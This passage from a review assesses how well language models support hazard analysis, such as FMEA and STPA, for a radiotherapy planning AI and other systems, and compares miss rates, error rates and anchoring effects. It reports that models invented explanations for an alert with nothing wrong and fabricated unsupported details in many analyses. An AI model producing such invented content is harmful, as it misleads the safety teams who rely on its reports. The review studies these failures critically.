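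Expert approval doesn't show that a threat list is complete either. Security experts mostly agreed that threat scenarios from *Auspex* (2025), another language-model tool, were realistic, but a list of realistic threats can still omit the worst one.

### Hazard lists for an AI radiotherapy planner

The most relevant health-care study, *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), investigated whether language models could add to two existing FMEAs of the Radiation Planning Assistant, AI software that outlines organs and tumours and plans radiotherapy. Experts had carried out both FMEAs, which listed 68 and 290 possible failures.

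A team that included physicists, software developers and quality engineers used four language models, with each person choosing their own prompts. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team removed 67 duplicates and another 44 that were vague, implausible or outside the software's workflow, which left 79 new failures.

Only three of the 79 scored above 125, the earlier study's threshold for high risk. The highest-scoring one was that users skip quality checks because they assume the software has already done them. The researchers call this new because it comes from confusion about roles, whereas an earlier analysis attributed missing checks to excessive trust in automation. The distinction is weak, since someone who assumes the software has checked everything is also trusting it too much.

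The fourth-highest was biased output for "specific ethnic groups". This is a learned failure and worth testing, but the description doesn't name a group or explain why the model would fail for it.

The study doesn't show that finding the new failures required a language model. A second team of people might also have found many of them, since each of the two antibiotic teams found only about a third of the failures the other found. To test this, researchers would have to give another expert team the same amount of time without a model.

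The models were much less useful for setting priorities. They gave the 79 failures an average risk score of 110, compared with the experts' 36, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. They were also barely better than guessing at picking which of two failures the experts considered riskier, with a concordance of 0.53, where chance would give 0.5. Nair and colleagues nevertheless call this modest agreement.

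### How many hazards do the models miss or invent?

Nair and colleagues don't report a miss rate. They removed failures that the earlier analyses had already found, but didn't count how many of those the models found again.

The nearest evidence for a miss rate in health care comes from incidents that have already happened. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models the descriptions of 19 radiotherapy incidents and compared the causes they suggested with those in expert reports. Identifying the cause of a past incident is easier than foreseeing a hazard, because the description may contain clues. The reports were also public, so they might have been in the models' training data.

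*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a paper on how AI assistance affects safety analysis, cites error rates from two further studies, one on HAZOP and the other on STPA.

| Task | Missed | False or in need of correction |
|---|---|---|
| New failures of the radiotherapy planner (Nair and colleagues) | Not reported | 23% of suggestions were vague, implausible or irrelevant |
| Causes of past radiotherapy incidents (Wang and colleagues) | 20–31% of the causes in the expert reports | 8–23% of suggested causes were wrong, in the experts' judgement |
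| HAZOP scenarios from four models (cited by Siddique) | Not given | 63–81% were not valid |
| Unsafe control actions from ChatGPT-4 (cited by Siddique) | Not given | About half needed correction |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that one method suits language models better than another. Wang and colleagues also found fabricated or unsupported details in 11% to 61% of the analyses, depending on the model, though they considered most of these minor. When given a routine alert in which nothing had gone wrong, three models invented explanations and the fourth declined to produce an analysis.

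Language models may miss some kinds of threat more often than others. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found recurring problems with missed rare hazards and with generic and duplicate entries. Few of the papers dealt with medical devices. In a test on mobile networks, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) found that models usually recognised that eavesdropping discloses information but overlooked the further attacks it makes possible. In the sepsis example, a model might similarly list the low score but omit its effect on the nurse's own check.

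Language models seem well suited to working through fixed prompts, and Hong and colleagues found them effective at applying STPA to a system that contained machine learning. But a full table is weak evidence of a thorough analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that analysed itself and filled in all 156 slots for unsafe control actions. It marked none "not applicable", although human analysts do use that answer. The same paper found that the thoroughness of standard STPA varied more than threefold between models from five vendors.

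### What the group might gain or lose

The argument for these tools is that they save time and recall published threats. ThreatFinderAI supports the claim about recall, at least for security threats, because four non-specialists reached the experts' list with its help. The claim about time is harder to assess. Siddique mentions vendors who promise to cut certification effort by 60–80%, but neither Nair and colleagues nor von der Assen and colleagues measured time saved. People also have to check the output, which would take 38 person-hours if six people spent two minutes together on each of 190 suggestions.

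The radiotherapy study gives some support to the objection that the tools don't know local practice. Two groups of users in South Africa reviewed the ten highest-scoring failures. They found several plausible but had not encountered most of them. They said that physicists in their hospitals check the plans and cancer doctors review them again, which makes a skipped check less likely. They worried more about someone accidentally exporting the wrong plan, which ranked ninth.

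A hospital could include such details in its description of the system. With the sepsis tool, a language model could then write about the paper notes and the single computer trolley, but somebody would first have to learn about them from the night nurse. The models in both radiotherapy studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well miss fewer published hazards, but somebody would still have to include local details like the trolley in the description.

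The objection that a draft would anchor the group is plausible, but it appears not to have been tested for hazard analysis. Siddique argues that people who begin by reading an AI-written analysis adopt its categories, spend most of their effort checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it omits, and that managers may give them less time. He proposes that these four effects multiply. His estimate that checking takes 60–70% of reviewers' effort doesn't come from an experiment.

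An invented example shows why the size of the effects matters. Suppose a group working alone finds 60% of the hazards, a language model finds 40%, and each misses hazards independently of the other. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 76%. Now suppose the group reads the model's list first, and each of the four effects reduces what the group finds by 15%. The group's share falls to 0.6 × 0.85⁴ ≈ 31%, and the combined total to about 59%, slightly less than the group would find without the model. If each effect were only 5%, the total would be about 69%, which is more than the group would find without the model.

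The closest experiment that Siddique cites involved 758 business consultants. AI assistance reduced their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This makes the concern credible, but the experiment did not test ward teams looking for hazards.

None of these studies tested whether people lose a shared understanding when software draws the diagram. Researchers could test this by having some groups draw the sepsis diagram and others review a finished one. A month later, they could ask the nurses and developers separately what happens when a lactate result is late, and compare their answers.

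Until somebody runs such a test, the safer order is the one suggested for checklists, in which the group draws its own diagram before seeing the software's suggestions. Siddique's theory also favours this order over starting from an AI draft, although people may still lose confidence in a hazard that the software didn't list. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend linking every suggestion to its source and recording the assumptions behind it and the expert's decision. Readers of the hazard log could then tell which entries came from ward staff.
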